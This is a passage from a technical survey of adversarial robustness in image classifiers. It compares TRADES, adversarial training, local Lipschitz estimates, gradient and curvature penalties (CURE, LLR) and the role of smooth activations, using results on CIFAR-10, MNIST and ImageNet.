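A network that gives the same output for every image makes the second term exactly zero. *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses* (2020) points out the same degenerate solution for a related penalty, the squared change in output. Only the accuracy term rules it out, so increasing the weight $\beta$ can reduce clean accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\beta$ from 0.1 to 5 for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy at a radius of 0.031 rose from 26.5% to 50.6%, while clean accuracy fell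 from 91.3% to 81.7%. On MNIST, at a radius of 0.1, the same increase raised robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With a larger CIFAR-10 network and a weight of 6, TRADES reached 84.9% clean and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same 20-step attack. With 1,000 attack steps, the robust accuracy of TRADES fell only to 56.4%.

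### Estimating the local constant

To test whether such methods really make networks smoother, Yang and colleagues defined an empirical local Lipschitz constant,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\frac{\|f(x_i)-f(x_i')\|_1}{\|x_i-x_i'\|_\infty}.$$

For each test image $x_i$, the numerator is the sum of the absolute changes in the outputs, and the denominator is the largest change to any pixel. A search similar to PGD looks for the point $x_i'$ with the highest ratio. In each of ten steps, it computes the gradient of the ratio, takes a step of size $\varepsilon/5$ to increase the ratio, and returns to the permitted neighbourhood if it has left. The local Lipschitz constant is the average of the final ratios over the images.

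The search may miss the steepest point, so each ratio is a lower bound on the local constant at that image. Averaging the ratios can also hide a few very steep neighbourhoods among many flat ones. Using the average in the formula for the certified radius would therefore give a radius with no guarantee.

Gradient-based estimates can also fail. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives a counterexample to CLEVER, a method that samples random points near an image, computes the gradient at each and extrapolates to the largest slope. The counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a network, rounding each pixel up to one of 255 levels. Pictures stored with 8 bits per pixel hardly change, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER estimates a Lipschitz constant of zero. A staircase has no finite Lipschitz constant,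 so Goodfellow replaced its jumps with narrow ramps. If each ramp occupies a millionth of a step, a random image of 3,072 numbers misses all the ramps about 99.7% of the time, while the slope on a ramp is a million times what it would be without the staircase. Narrowing the ramps therefore increases the true constant while pushing the estimate towards zero.

*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) argues that CLEVER uses raw scores, which avoids the vanishing gradients that very confident probabilities produce, and that random sampling is likely to reach points outside any small region where the gradient is masked. It acknowledges that layers without a useful derivative, such as the staircase, remain a concern. Yang and colleagues' ratio is somewhat safer because it compares the outputs at two points, but the search still needs a gradient to find the second one.

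The constant also grows with the scale of the scores and depends on whether $f$ outputs scores or probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2 in every $\ell_p$ norm, so a constant of 26 for the scores implies at most 13 for the probabilities. The gap between the two constants is much larger for confident predictions, because the probabilities barely change when the scores do. Constants from two papers can be compared only if they use the same outputs, norms and radius.

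### The CIFAR-10 measurements of 2020

Yang and colleagues trained the same wide 40-layer network on CIFAR-10 with several methods and measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD at a radius of 0.031. The last column gives robust accuracy on the training images, calculated from their reported gaps. Today's best models are far more robust, but the comparison between methods is still useful.

| Training method | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Empirical local constant | Robust accuracy on training images (%) |
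|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8 | 0.0 | 425.7 | 0.0 |
| Gradient regularisation | 80.7 | 21.3 | 28.5 | 25.3 |
| Local linear regularisation | 91.4 | 22.1 | 94.7 | 26.6 |
| Robust self-training, weight 2 | 83.9 | 41.8 | 23.8 | 85.3 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5 | 43.5 | 26.2 | 93.5 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 85.0 | 43.7 | 28.0 | 88.3 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 85.6 | 46.6 | 22.4 | 94.3 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 84.5 | 48.6 | 13.1 | 91.2 |

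Gradient regularisation penalises a steep loss at each image, local linear regularisation penalises a loss that curves near the image, and robust self-training adds the ordinary loss to the adversarial one. Adversarial training lowered the local Lipschitz constant from 425.7 by a factor of 16, and TRADES at its strongest setting, a weight of 6, lowered it by a factor of 33. At a distance of 0.031, the ten outputs change by 13.2 in total with the original constant, by 0.81 after adversarial training, and by 0.40 after TRADES.

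A low local Lipschitz constant does not guarantee high robust accuracy. Gradient regularisation has a constant of 28.5, close to the 26.2 of adversarial training and the 28.0 of TRADES with a weight of 1, but its robust accuracy is half as high as theirs. Local linear regularisation has about the same robust accuracy as gradient regularisation under this attack, though its constant is more than three times as large. For robust self-training, increasing the weight on the adversarial loss from 0.5 to 2 raised both the constant, from 20.7 to 23.8, and the robust accuracy, from 39.6% to 41.8%.

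Margins are part of the explanation. By the argument behind the certified radius, with the $\ell_1$ norm on the outputs, a prediction is safe at radius $\varepsilon$ if its margin exceeds $\varepsilon L(x,\varepsilon)$. At the average constant for gradient regularisation, a margin of 0.88 would be enough. But PGD flipped 59% of the test images from right to wrong, so each of these must have had either a smaller margin or a neighbourhood steeper than the average. We can't tell which from the averages. Even on the training images, the network with gradient regularisation resisted the attack only 25% of the time, compared with 93% for adversarial training, so it never learned wide margins on them.

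A stronger attack that targets each wrong class in turn lowered most robust accuracies by one to three points, but accuracy with local linear regularisation fell from 22.1% to 14.6%. Accuracy with gradient regularisation fell to 19.2%, still below the 42.1% for adversarial training.

The same mismatch appeared on Restricted ImageNet, at a radius of 0.005. Ordinary training gave a local Lipschitz constant of 32,229 and a robust accuracy of 7.9%, while adversarial training gave 288 and 82.3%. TRADES with a weight of 1 had a constant of 2,145, more than twice gradient regularisation's 887, but its robust accuracy was higher, at 79.9% against 62.1%. Yang and colleagues conclude that local smoothness mostly correlates with robust accuracy. That holds for the large differences in their tables but not for the small ones, and they trained each network only once.

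### Small and large networks on MNIST

They also trained two networks on MNIST, one with two convolutional and two fully connected layers and a larger one with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. The table gives the clean accuracy, the robust accuracy at a radius of 0.1 and the empirical local Lipschitz constant.

| Training method | Small: clean (%) | Small: robust (%) | Small: constant | Large: clean (%) | Large: robust (%) | Large: constant |
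|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.2 | 59.8 | 67.3 | 99.5 | 86.0 | 23.1 |
| Adversarial training | 99.3 | 97.2 | 8.8 | 99.5 | 98.0 | 6.1 |
| TRADES, weight 1 | 99.3 | 96.6 | 9.7 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 4.7 |
| TRADES, weight 3 | 99.0 | 96.7 | 7.8 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 2.1 |
| TRADES, weight 6 | 97.5 | 93.7 | 2.9 | 99.6 | 98.7 | 1.4 |

The larger network was both smoother and more accurate in every row. Excluding ordinary training, its lead in accuracy was widest at the strongest TRADES weight. On the small network, raising the weight from 3 to 6 more than halved the local Lipschitz constant but lowered robust accuracy by three points. Its clean accuracy on the training images also fell, from 99.2% to 97.5%, so it was underfitting. The large network became smoother over the same range and lost almost no accuracy. We would expect this if the small network lacked the capacity to be flat around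 every digit and still tell the digits apart, but it isn't proof, because training may have missed a better solution.

The small network with the strongest TRADES setting had a local Lipschitz constant of 2.9, compared with 6.1 for the large network after plain adversarial training, but its robust accuracy was more than four points lower. A network can always become smoother by giving up some distinctions between classes, and this loss can't be detected from the constant alone.

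### The gap between training and test images

In the CIFAR-10 table, the gap between training and test results is larger than the gap between methods. After adversarial training, the network resisted PGD on 93% of its training images but 44% of the test images. Its clean accuracy was 16 points lower on the test images than on the training images, compared with 6 points lower after ordinary training. The robust deep networks were smoother than the ordinary one but generalised worse. Yang and colleagues contrast this with linear classifiers, where a small Lipschitz constant means a large margin and so better accuracy on new data.

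They tried to narrow the gap with dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network cannot depend on any one of them. On CIFAR-10, with a fifth of the units off, the robust accuracy of TRADES with a weight of 6 rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and its local Lipschitz constant fell from 13.1 to 8.1. On SVHN, with half of the units off, its robust accuracy rose from 58.1% to 63.2%, its clean accuracy rose from 91.8% to 93.5%, and its constant fell from 5.2 to 3.3.

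Dropout shrank the gap between training and test robustness by far more than it improved test robustness. For TRADES on CIFAR-10, the gap fell from 42.7 to 26.5 points, but robust test accuracy rose by less than 4 points. The rest of the reduction came from lower robust accuracy on the training images, which dropped from 91% to 79%. Dropout mainly stopped the network from fitting perturbations of the training images so closely, and only part of that effect carried over to new images.

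Yang and colleagues write that dropout lowers the local Lipschitz constant for all methods, but in their own CIFAR-10 results it raised the constant from 26.2 to 31.6 for adversarial training and from 23.8 to 34.5 for robust self-training. Robust accuracy also fell slightly for both. The only robust method on that dataset for which dropout lowered the constant was TRADES, which directly penalizes changes in the output.

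### Later measurements

Later work has changed smoothness deliberately and measured the effect on robustness, which is better evidence than a correlation across training methods. *Data-Driven Lipschitz Continuity* (2024) took trained networks and compressed the inputs of one layer into a narrower range, chosen by a single pass over the training data. This lowered an empirical Lipschitz constant without retraining and improved robust accuracy enough to top the RobustBench leaderboard at the time for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) used Yang and colleagues' measure to tune a curvature penalty. A stronger penalty made the network smoother overall, but beyond some strength the network performed worse.

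*Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) compared two small networks with about 45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and global Lipschitz bounds of 15.2 and 7,619. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more gradually as attacks grew stronger. Matching clean accuracy removes one confounder, but the networks also had different training algorithms. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) addressed the weakness of gradient search by computing upper bounds on the local constant. A network trained with a penalty on its Jacobian had smaller bounds and fewer successful attacks than an ordinary one at every radius from 1/256 to 1/2. Each experiment compared only one pair of networks, which differed widely in smoothness.

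*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) varied the number of parameters and used the largest Jacobian norm found on sampled inputs as a lower bound on the global Lipschitz constant. Among residual and fully connected networks, this bound was smaller for those with higher robust accuracy.

The constant is less useful for choosing between robust methods. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* searched for the largest ratio of output change to input change near CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, using 20 steps of PGD at 8/255, and kept the largest value from ten runs. On CIFAR-10, the constant was 0.0319 after ordinary training and 0.0089 after adversarial training. These values are thousands of times smaller than those of Yang and colleagues, mostly because the outputs and norms differ. AdvCL and the paper's own method, which also arrange the network's internal features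 by similarity, had constants of 0.0054 and 0.0036. Their robust accuracies under AutoAttack were 41.1% and 52.1%, compared with 38.2% for adversarial training. On this dataset, though, the smoother networks were also more robust.

On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, this order did not hold. The constant was 0.0493 for adversarial training, 0.0263 for AdvCL and 0.0623 for the paper's own method, and their accuracies under AutoAttack were 14.6%, 16.8% and 19.0% respectively. The network with the largest constant was the hardest to fool, which is possible if its larger margins more than made up for its steeper slopes.

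## Gradient and curvature penalties as cheaper substitutes

Adversarial training makes networks smoother near the data, but it takes much more computation than ordinary training. Each PGD step requires one forward and one backward pass through the network, as does the weight update, so training with $k$ steps needs $2(k+1)$ passes per batch, while ordinary training needs 2. On ImageNet, researchers have used thirty steps, or 62 passes. A penalty computed at the clean image would avoid most of this work, if it flattened the loss across the whole neighbourhood and not just at the image itself.

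### From the worst-case loss to the input gradient

Over a short enough distance, the loss is nearly linear in the input:

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x).$$

The input gradient $\nabla\ell(x)$ lists the rates at which the loss changes with each pixel. As with the linear classifier in the previous section, the worst perturbation under an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. Under an $\ell_2$ limit, the worst perturbation points straight along the gradient and raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2$. Both cases follow from one formula,

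$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_*,$$

where the dual norm $\|g\|_*$ is the largest value of $\delta\cdot g$ over all $\delta$ of norm at most 1. The $\ell_1$ norm is dual to $\ell_\infty$, and $\ell_2$ is its own dual. Training on the right-hand side replaces the search for a perturbation with an input-gradient penalty.

For example, if all 3,072 gradient entries of a CIFAR-10 image have size 0.001, an attack at 8/255 raises the loss by about 0.096. Random noise of the same size per pixel typically changes the loss by only 0.0017, because most of the random changes cancel.

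*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) uses this linear approximation to connect two older defences, adversarial training and gradient penalties. An attacker who treats the loss as linear needs only one step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$. An early form of adversarial training averages the clean loss and the loss after an FGSM step. To first order, this average equals the clean loss plus the gradient penalty $\frac{\varepsilon}{2}\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_1$, so the two defences are nearly the same for small $\varepsilon$.

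To test the approximation, they trained copies of one convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using gradient penalties, single-step attacks or seven-step PGD, each at many strengths. All three methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability, and a network's average gradient norm predicted its vulnerability almost perfectly, regardless of training method. But the test attack changed each pixel by at most 0.5% of its range, about a sixth of the usual 8/255. Since a linear approximation gets worse with distance, these results don't show that the methods match at larger radii.

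Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also explained why ordinary networks have large input gradients. A unit with $d$ inputs usually starts with random weights of size about $1/\sqrt d$, so that signals neither grow nor fade from layer to layer. An $\ell_\infty$ attack adds up the sizes of all $d$ weights, so its effect grows like $d/\sqrt d=\sqrt d$. They proved that the same growth holds for deep fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks at the start of training. A 224-by-224 ImageNet image has 49 times as many inputs as a CIFAR-10 image, so an attack of the same size per pixel should raise the loss about seven times as much. When they enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, the gradients of trained networks still grew with $\sqrt d$, unless adversarial training was strong enough to prevent this.

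### Differentiating twice

The input-gradient penalty predates research on adversarial examples. Harris Drucker and Yann LeCun introduced it in the early 1990s, under the name double backpropagation, to improve accuracy on new data. They reasoned that a slight change in the input should not change the loss much.

Training with the penalty requires a second derivative. Consider a model with a single weight $w$, output $wx$ and loss $\frac12(wx-y)^2$. One backward pass gives the input gradient, $w(wx-y)$. Reducing the square of this gradient requires differentiating the result of the backward pass with respect to $w$. In a deep network, the software records every operation of the first backward pass and then runs another backward pass through that record.

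Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, counted five passes per batch for training with an input-gradient penalty and eight for adversarial training with three PGD steps. The times they measured were in nearly the same ratio. On a Swin Transformer, an image network that relates patches to one another within small windows, a batch took 1.85 seconds with the penalty and 2.94 with adversarial training, compared with 0.75 for ordinary training.

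The second derivative can be avoided. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, compute the gradient once, keep only its direction $d$, scaled to length 1, and then measure how much the loss rises over a short step $h$ in that direction:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2\;\approx\;\frac1h\,\big[\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)\big].$$

The penalty is the square of this slope. Training treats $d$ as a constant, so it needs only two ordinary backward passes. On CIFAR-10 networks, this was about 50% faster than double backpropagation.

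The first results against attacks came from Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), who added the term $\lambda\|\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2$ to the loss of small convolutional networks for digits and letters in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*. Against FGSM perturbations computed for other networks, the penalty generally gave better protection than adversarial training when the perturbations were larger than those used in training. Perturbations computed on the penalised networks themselves still fooled them. Ross and Doshi-Velez also noticed that many perturbations that fooled a penalised network made the digit look like the wrong answer to a person too.

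Their tests showed that small gradients can make a network seem more robust than it is. Another defence, defensive distillation, pushed the input gradients so close to zero on two of the three datasets that the computer rounded them to zero. FGSM then returned the original images, so the network seemed robust, but it no longer did when they used perturbations generated from other networks.

### A flat spot beside a cliff

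The penalty measures the slope at the image itself, so it can miss a steep rise nearby. Take a classifier with one input $t$, two classes and a training example at $t=0$. Suppose that the correct class leads by

$$s(t)=5-1000\max(0,\,t-0.01),$$

which a single ReLU unit can produce. For $t$ up to 0.01 the lead stays at 5, the loss is 0.0067 and the input gradient is exactly zero, so the penalty is also zero. Past 0.01 the lead collapses. The prediction flips at $t=0.015$, and at $t=0.031$, the usual CIFAR-10 radius, the loss is 16. PGD can miss this as well. About two-thirds of its possible starting points lie on the flat part, where the gradient gives it no direction to move.

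The loss can rise sharply near a confident prediction even when its gradient there is small and the scores have no kinks. The classifier in the previous section with scores $10+1000t$ and 0 has a slope of 1000 everywhere, but at $t=0$ it is so confident that the gradient of the cross-entropy loss has a magnitude of only about 0.045. The linear formula predicts that the loss will rise by 0.0014 within a radius of 0.031, but it actually rises by 21.

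Finlay and Oberman turned this problem into a condition for robustness. Let $M(x)$ be the margin of a correctly classified image, and let $\omega(\varepsilon)$ be the largest error that the linear approximation of the margin makes within distance $\varepsilon$ of any image. No perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ can change the prediction if

$$M(x) > \varepsilon\,\|\nabla M(x)\|_*+\omega(\varepsilon).$$

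A network therefore needs wide margins, small gradients and a small approximation error, but the input-gradient penalty directly targets only the gradients. In the kinked example, the margin is 5 and the gradient is 0, but the approximation error $\omega(0.031)$ is at least 21. Finlay and Oberman argue that their finite-difference version of the penalty also helps reduce the error, because it compares the loss at two points a distance $h$ apart.

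Finlay and Oberman compared a gradient penalty with adversarial training on a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network, attacking 1,000 test images with four methods, including one that doesn't use gradients. The penalty took about half as long as adversarial training at a radius of 2/255 and was somewhat less accurate, though they describe it as competitive. With the stronger penalty, the network reached 91.0% accuracy on clean images, 81.5% under attack at 2/255 and 41.3% at 8/255, after 5.2 hours of training. Seven-step adversarial training at 2/255 gave 93.8%, 83.2% and 46.1% in 10.8 hours. Training at 8/255 instead took 12.1 hours and raised accuracy under attack at that radius to 54.0%, but lowered clean accuracy to 83.7%.

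The condition on $M(x)$ would give a certificate if $\omega$ were known exactly, but Finlay and Oberman could only estimate it from samples. For the strongly penalised network, the estimate implied an error of at most 55.3% at 8/255, but the attacks produced an error of 58.7%.

On ImageNet, the penalty increased training time by about two-thirds, to 34 hours on four consumer graphics cards. $\ell_\infty$ attacks of size 2/255 pushed the correct answer out of the penalized network's top five guesses for 53% of images, compared with 90% for an ordinary network. At 8/255, the penalized network's figure rose to 96%. It was trained with an $\ell_2$ penalty, though, and did better against $\ell_2$ attacks, which needed perturbations about three times as large on average as they did against the ordinary network.

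### Penalising curvature

The linear approximation is inaccurate where the loss curves, so one fix is to penalise curvature. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) first checked whether adversarial training flattens the loss. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, trained it for a few more epochs on adversarially perturbed images, and measured the eigenvalues of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. A large eigenvalue means that the slope changes quickly along some direction. The eigenvalues fell sharply after the extra training.

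Accuracy under attack was consistent with this. Before the extra training, one FGSM step at 4/255 reduced the original network's accuracy to 38%, and twenty PGD steps reduced it to 0.2%. Afterwards, accuracy was 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD. If the loss is close to linear, further steps do little more damage than the first.

They also estimated how curvature limits robustness. Suppose that the loss has to rise by $c$ before the prediction changes, and let $g$ be the input gradient and $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. Under a quadratic approximation, moving a distance $\alpha$ raises the loss by at most $\|g\|\alpha+\frac12\nu\alpha^2$. Setting this equal to $c$ and solving for $\alpha$ gives a lower limit on the smallest perturbation $r^*$ that changes the prediction:

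$$\|r^*\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{\|g\|}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1+\frac{2\nu c}{\|g\|^2}}-1\right).$$

With $\|g\|=1$ and $c=1$, the limit is close to 1 when the curvature $\nu$ is near zero, 0.36 when $\nu=10$ and 0.13 when $\nu=100$. As the gradient shrinks to zero, the limit approaches $\sqrt{2c/\nu}$, which is 0.14 for $\nu=100$, so removing the gradient entirely hardly helps when the curvature is high.

To penalise every direction, training would have to measure how the gradient changes along each of 3,072 directions, with a backward pass for each. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that only a few directions have high curvature and that the gradient tends to point along the most curved one. The cosine of the angle between the two was 0.43 in the ordinary network and 0.90 after the adversarial training, while two random directions would have a cosine of about 0.02. Their method, curvature regularisation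 (CURE), therefore compares the gradient at the image with the gradient a short step away:

$$\|\nabla\ell(x+hz)-\nabla\ell(x)\|_2^2,\qquad z=\frac{\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))}{\|\mathrm{sign}(\nabla\ell(x))\|_2}.$$

The step length $h$ matters because a ReLU network is piecewise linear, so the second derivatives of its scores are zero almost everywhere. In the kinked example, the curvature at $t=0$ is zero, but the gradient at $t=0.02$ has magnitude about 993. Comparing gradients 0.02 apart would detect the cliff, while comparing them 0.005 apart would not. Because $z$ uses only the signs of the gradient entries, even a tiny gradient produces a full step.

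Twenty epochs of CURE on a normally trained 18-layer network raised its accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 from 0% to 36.3%. Adversarial training reached 43.7%. On a wider network, CURE reached 41.4% and adversarial training 45.8%. On SVHN at 12/255, the figures were 28.4% and 33%. To check that the gains did not come from hidden gradients, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also ran two other attacks on the wider network. A 100-step attack lowered its accuracy only to 41.1%, and a gradient-free attack left it at 44.5%.

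By one count, computing the penalty takes two backward passes, while a strong attack takes about ten. But the penalty consists of gradients, so training must also differentiate it with respect to the weights, and the actual saving is smaller than these counts suggest.

### Penalising departures from a straight line

Another way to save computation is to run adversarial training with fewer PGD steps, but this fails badly when there are too few. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) trained a wide 28-layer network on CIFAR-10 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps. Under the paper's strongest attack, robust accuracy was 0.0% with one or two training steps and about 46% with four or more. Training with one or two steps made the loss curve so sharply around each image that short attacks failed, but longer attacks could still find adversarial examples.

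They measured the bending as the largest error of the linear approximation within the permitted distance,

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)\big|.$$

During training, $\gamma$ was around 10 with one or two steps and around 0.1 with four or more. By the triangle inequality, no permitted perturbation can change the loss by more than

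$$|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|+\gamma(\varepsilon,x).$$

Their method, local linearity regularisation (LLR), penalises both terms. Its objective is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|\delta_{\rm LLR}\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|\Big],$$

where $\delta_{\rm LLR}$ is the perturbation at which the linear approximation is worst, and $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are weights. In the kinked example, the gradient term is zero and $\gamma$ is about 16, which accounts for the entire rise in the loss.

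LLR still needs an inner maximisation like PGD to find $\delta_{\rm LLR}$, but with far fewer steps. With only the $\gamma$ term, two steps were enough for 44.5% robust accuracy, while adversarial training with two steps had failed completely. The $\gamma$ term can work alone because, for cross-entropy, the gradient and the main part of the curvature come from the same Jacobian. If the correct class has probability $p$, and the curvature follows a standard quadratic approximation, then $|\delta\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|$ is at most $\sqrt{2\gamma/p}$. For $p=0.9$ and $\gamma=0.1$, this bound is 0.47. On ImageNet, however, adding the gradient term worked better.

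Qin and colleagues also retrained the competing methods with the same wide 28-layer design and smooth activation. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at 8/255 under an attack that seeks any wrong class and under a stronger one that tries each wrong class in turn.

| Training method | Clean (%) | Any wrong class (%) | Each wrong class in turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.1 | 54.0 | 48.8 |
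| CURE | 84.3 | 47.3 | 45.4 |
| TRADES | 87.4 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| LLR | 86.8 | 53.0 | 51.1 |

CURE trailed adversarial training by 3.4 points under the stronger attack. Adversarial training lost over five points between the weaker and stronger attacks, while LLR lost fewer than two, as we would expect if LLR left less curvature in the loss to mislead a weak attack. The ranking was the same on a deeper network, where LLR reached 52.8% and TRADES 50.5%. These gains are small, and LLR's main advantage is faster training on large images. On ImageNet, with a perturbation size of 4/255, a 152-layer network trained with two LLR steps reached 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy on 1,000 test images. Adversarial training with thirty steps reached 69.2% and 39.7%. Training took 7 hours with LLR and 36 hours with adversarial training on the same 128 processors.

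At 16/255, LLR needed ten steps, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%, compared with 64.1% for a published adversarially trained network. Robust accuracy was between 6% and 8% for every method. Qin and colleagues saw parts of other objects superimposed on the perturbed images, so keeping the prediction constant may not be the right goal at that radius.

### The plain penalty on a modern network

Both repairs rest on the assumption that the input gradient alone can't deliver robustness. In the CIFAR-10 comparison of 2020, a gradient penalty reached only half the robust accuracy of adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues challenged this assumption with the simplest gradient penalty, the $\ell_1$ norm of the input gradient at clean images. They set its weight to match a radius of 4/255 and trained a Swin Transformer on ImageNet for 100 epochs, starting from an ordinary trained network.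 They also trained the same network with three-step adversarial training, using the recipe behind the best ImageNet results at the time. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean (%) | At 1/255 (%) | At 2/255 (%) | At 4/255 (%) | Passes per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 5 |
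| Adversarial training, 3 steps | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 8 |

The penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy at 4/255 with about 63% of the computation, and without training on perturbed images. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.5% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The smaller gaps at 1/255 and 2/255 may overstate how well the penalty works, because adversarial training used perturbations of 4/255.

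Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tested radii up to 32/255, using PGD with 100 steps because AutoAttack was too slow. The accuracy gap between the penalised and adversarially trained networks grew with the radius but stayed below ten points. PGD is weaker than AutoAttack, and at 4/255 it left the penalised network with 54% accuracy, 2.4 points more than AutoAttack did. Other checks make hidden gradients unlikely. Doubling AutoAttack's iterations lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points, and perturbations transferred from the adversarially trained network were less effective than direct attacks.

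### Why the activation matters

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the improvement over earlier work to the activation function. Modern transformers use GeLU, a smooth version of ReLU. To isolate the activation function's effect, they replaced the ReLUs in a 50-layer convolutional network with GeLU or the similar SiLU, retrained it briefly, and then applied either the penalty or adversarial training for 50 epochs. They measured robust accuracy on ImageNet using AutoAttack at 4/255.

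| Activation | Penalty: clean (%) | Penalty: robust (%) | Adversarial training: clean (%) | Adversarial training: robust (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| GeLU | 60.3 | 30.0 | 59.3 | 32.6 |
| SiLU | 61.8 | 30.6 | 60.6 | 33.4 |

Smooth activations improved adversarial training by one or two points but training with the penalty by more than 23. The difference probably comes from the penalty's second backward pass, which uses the activation's second derivative. A ReLU's slope is either 0 or 1, so its second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. The second backward pass therefore doesn't capture how a change in the weights would move a unit across its kink, although each crossing changes the input gradient abruptly. Finlay and Oberman obtained some robustness with ReLU networks on CIFAR-10, but their finite-difference penalty compares losses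 on both sides of any kink within the step. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that even smooth networks collapsed without a small initial learning rate and an optimiser that adapts its steps to the size of the gradients.

FGSM training would take even less computation, at four passes per batch, but on the Swin Transformer it collapsed partway through. At epoch 57, the network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM but fewer than 10% under 100-step PGD. Training with the gradient penalty did not collapse in this way, even though the two methods agree to first order.

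On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, an 18-layer network trained with the penalty reached 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, compared with 69.8% and 42.1% for adversarial training. The adversarially trained network is a weak baseline, since Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues report 79.4% clean accuracy for an adversarially trained network of the same depth.

### What remains away from the image

The remaining gap on ImageNet seems to come from curvature near the images. At the images themselves, the penalised and adversarially trained Swin networks both have an average input-gradient norm of 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network, and their largest Hessian eigenvalues are nearly the same. Along the direction of an attack, though, curvature and gradient norm rise faster in the penalised network. Its loss starts lower than the adversarially trained network's and ends higher. A linear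 approximation between random points near an image also has about twice the average error in the penalised network. A smooth activation makes the gradient at the image a better guide to the surrounding region, but the penalty still controls the gradient only at the image.

The direction of the gradient matters as well as its size. In robust networks, the largest gradients lie along object edges, while in ordinary networks they tend to lie in the flat areas of the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer to align the gradients of its class scores with image edges, without penalising their size. The network reached 35.0% robust accuracy at 4/255, about 60% of what adversarial training achieved. The standard approximation depends only on the norm of the gradient, so it doesn't explain this result.

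Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, object that the penalty looks at one class at a time. They call a feature non-robust if its influence on the prediction fluctuates under slight changes to the input. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so penalising its gradient smooths only that probability. Non-robust features specific to other classes can then survive. Let $s_j$ be the score of class $j$, $p_j$ its probability and $y$ the correct class. The two gradients at issue are

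$$\nabla\ell=\sum_j p_j\,(\nabla s_j-\nabla s_y)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \nabla\log\sum_j e^{s_j}=\sum_j p_j\,\nabla s_j .$$

The expression on the left is the input gradient of the loss. Other classes contribute to it in proportion to their probabilities, so a rival class with a probability of 0.0001 adds very little, however steep its score is. If a perturbation raises that probability, the class becomes dangerous and the loss rises faster than the linear formula predicts. On this reading, the objection concerns one source of the curvature that CURE and LLR are meant to remove.

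Yang, Akhtar and colleagues propose penalising the expression on the right instead. They treat $\sum_j e^{s_j}$ as an unnormalised probability density over images, regardless of class. For the classifier with scores $10+1000t$ and 0, the input gradient of the loss at $t=0$ has size 0.045, while the gradient of this log density is almost 1000, so the new penalty is large on this steep slope. However, adding the same function to every score changes the density without changing any predictions. The penalty can also miss steep slopes where two classes are equally likely, because opposite slopes in their scores cancel.

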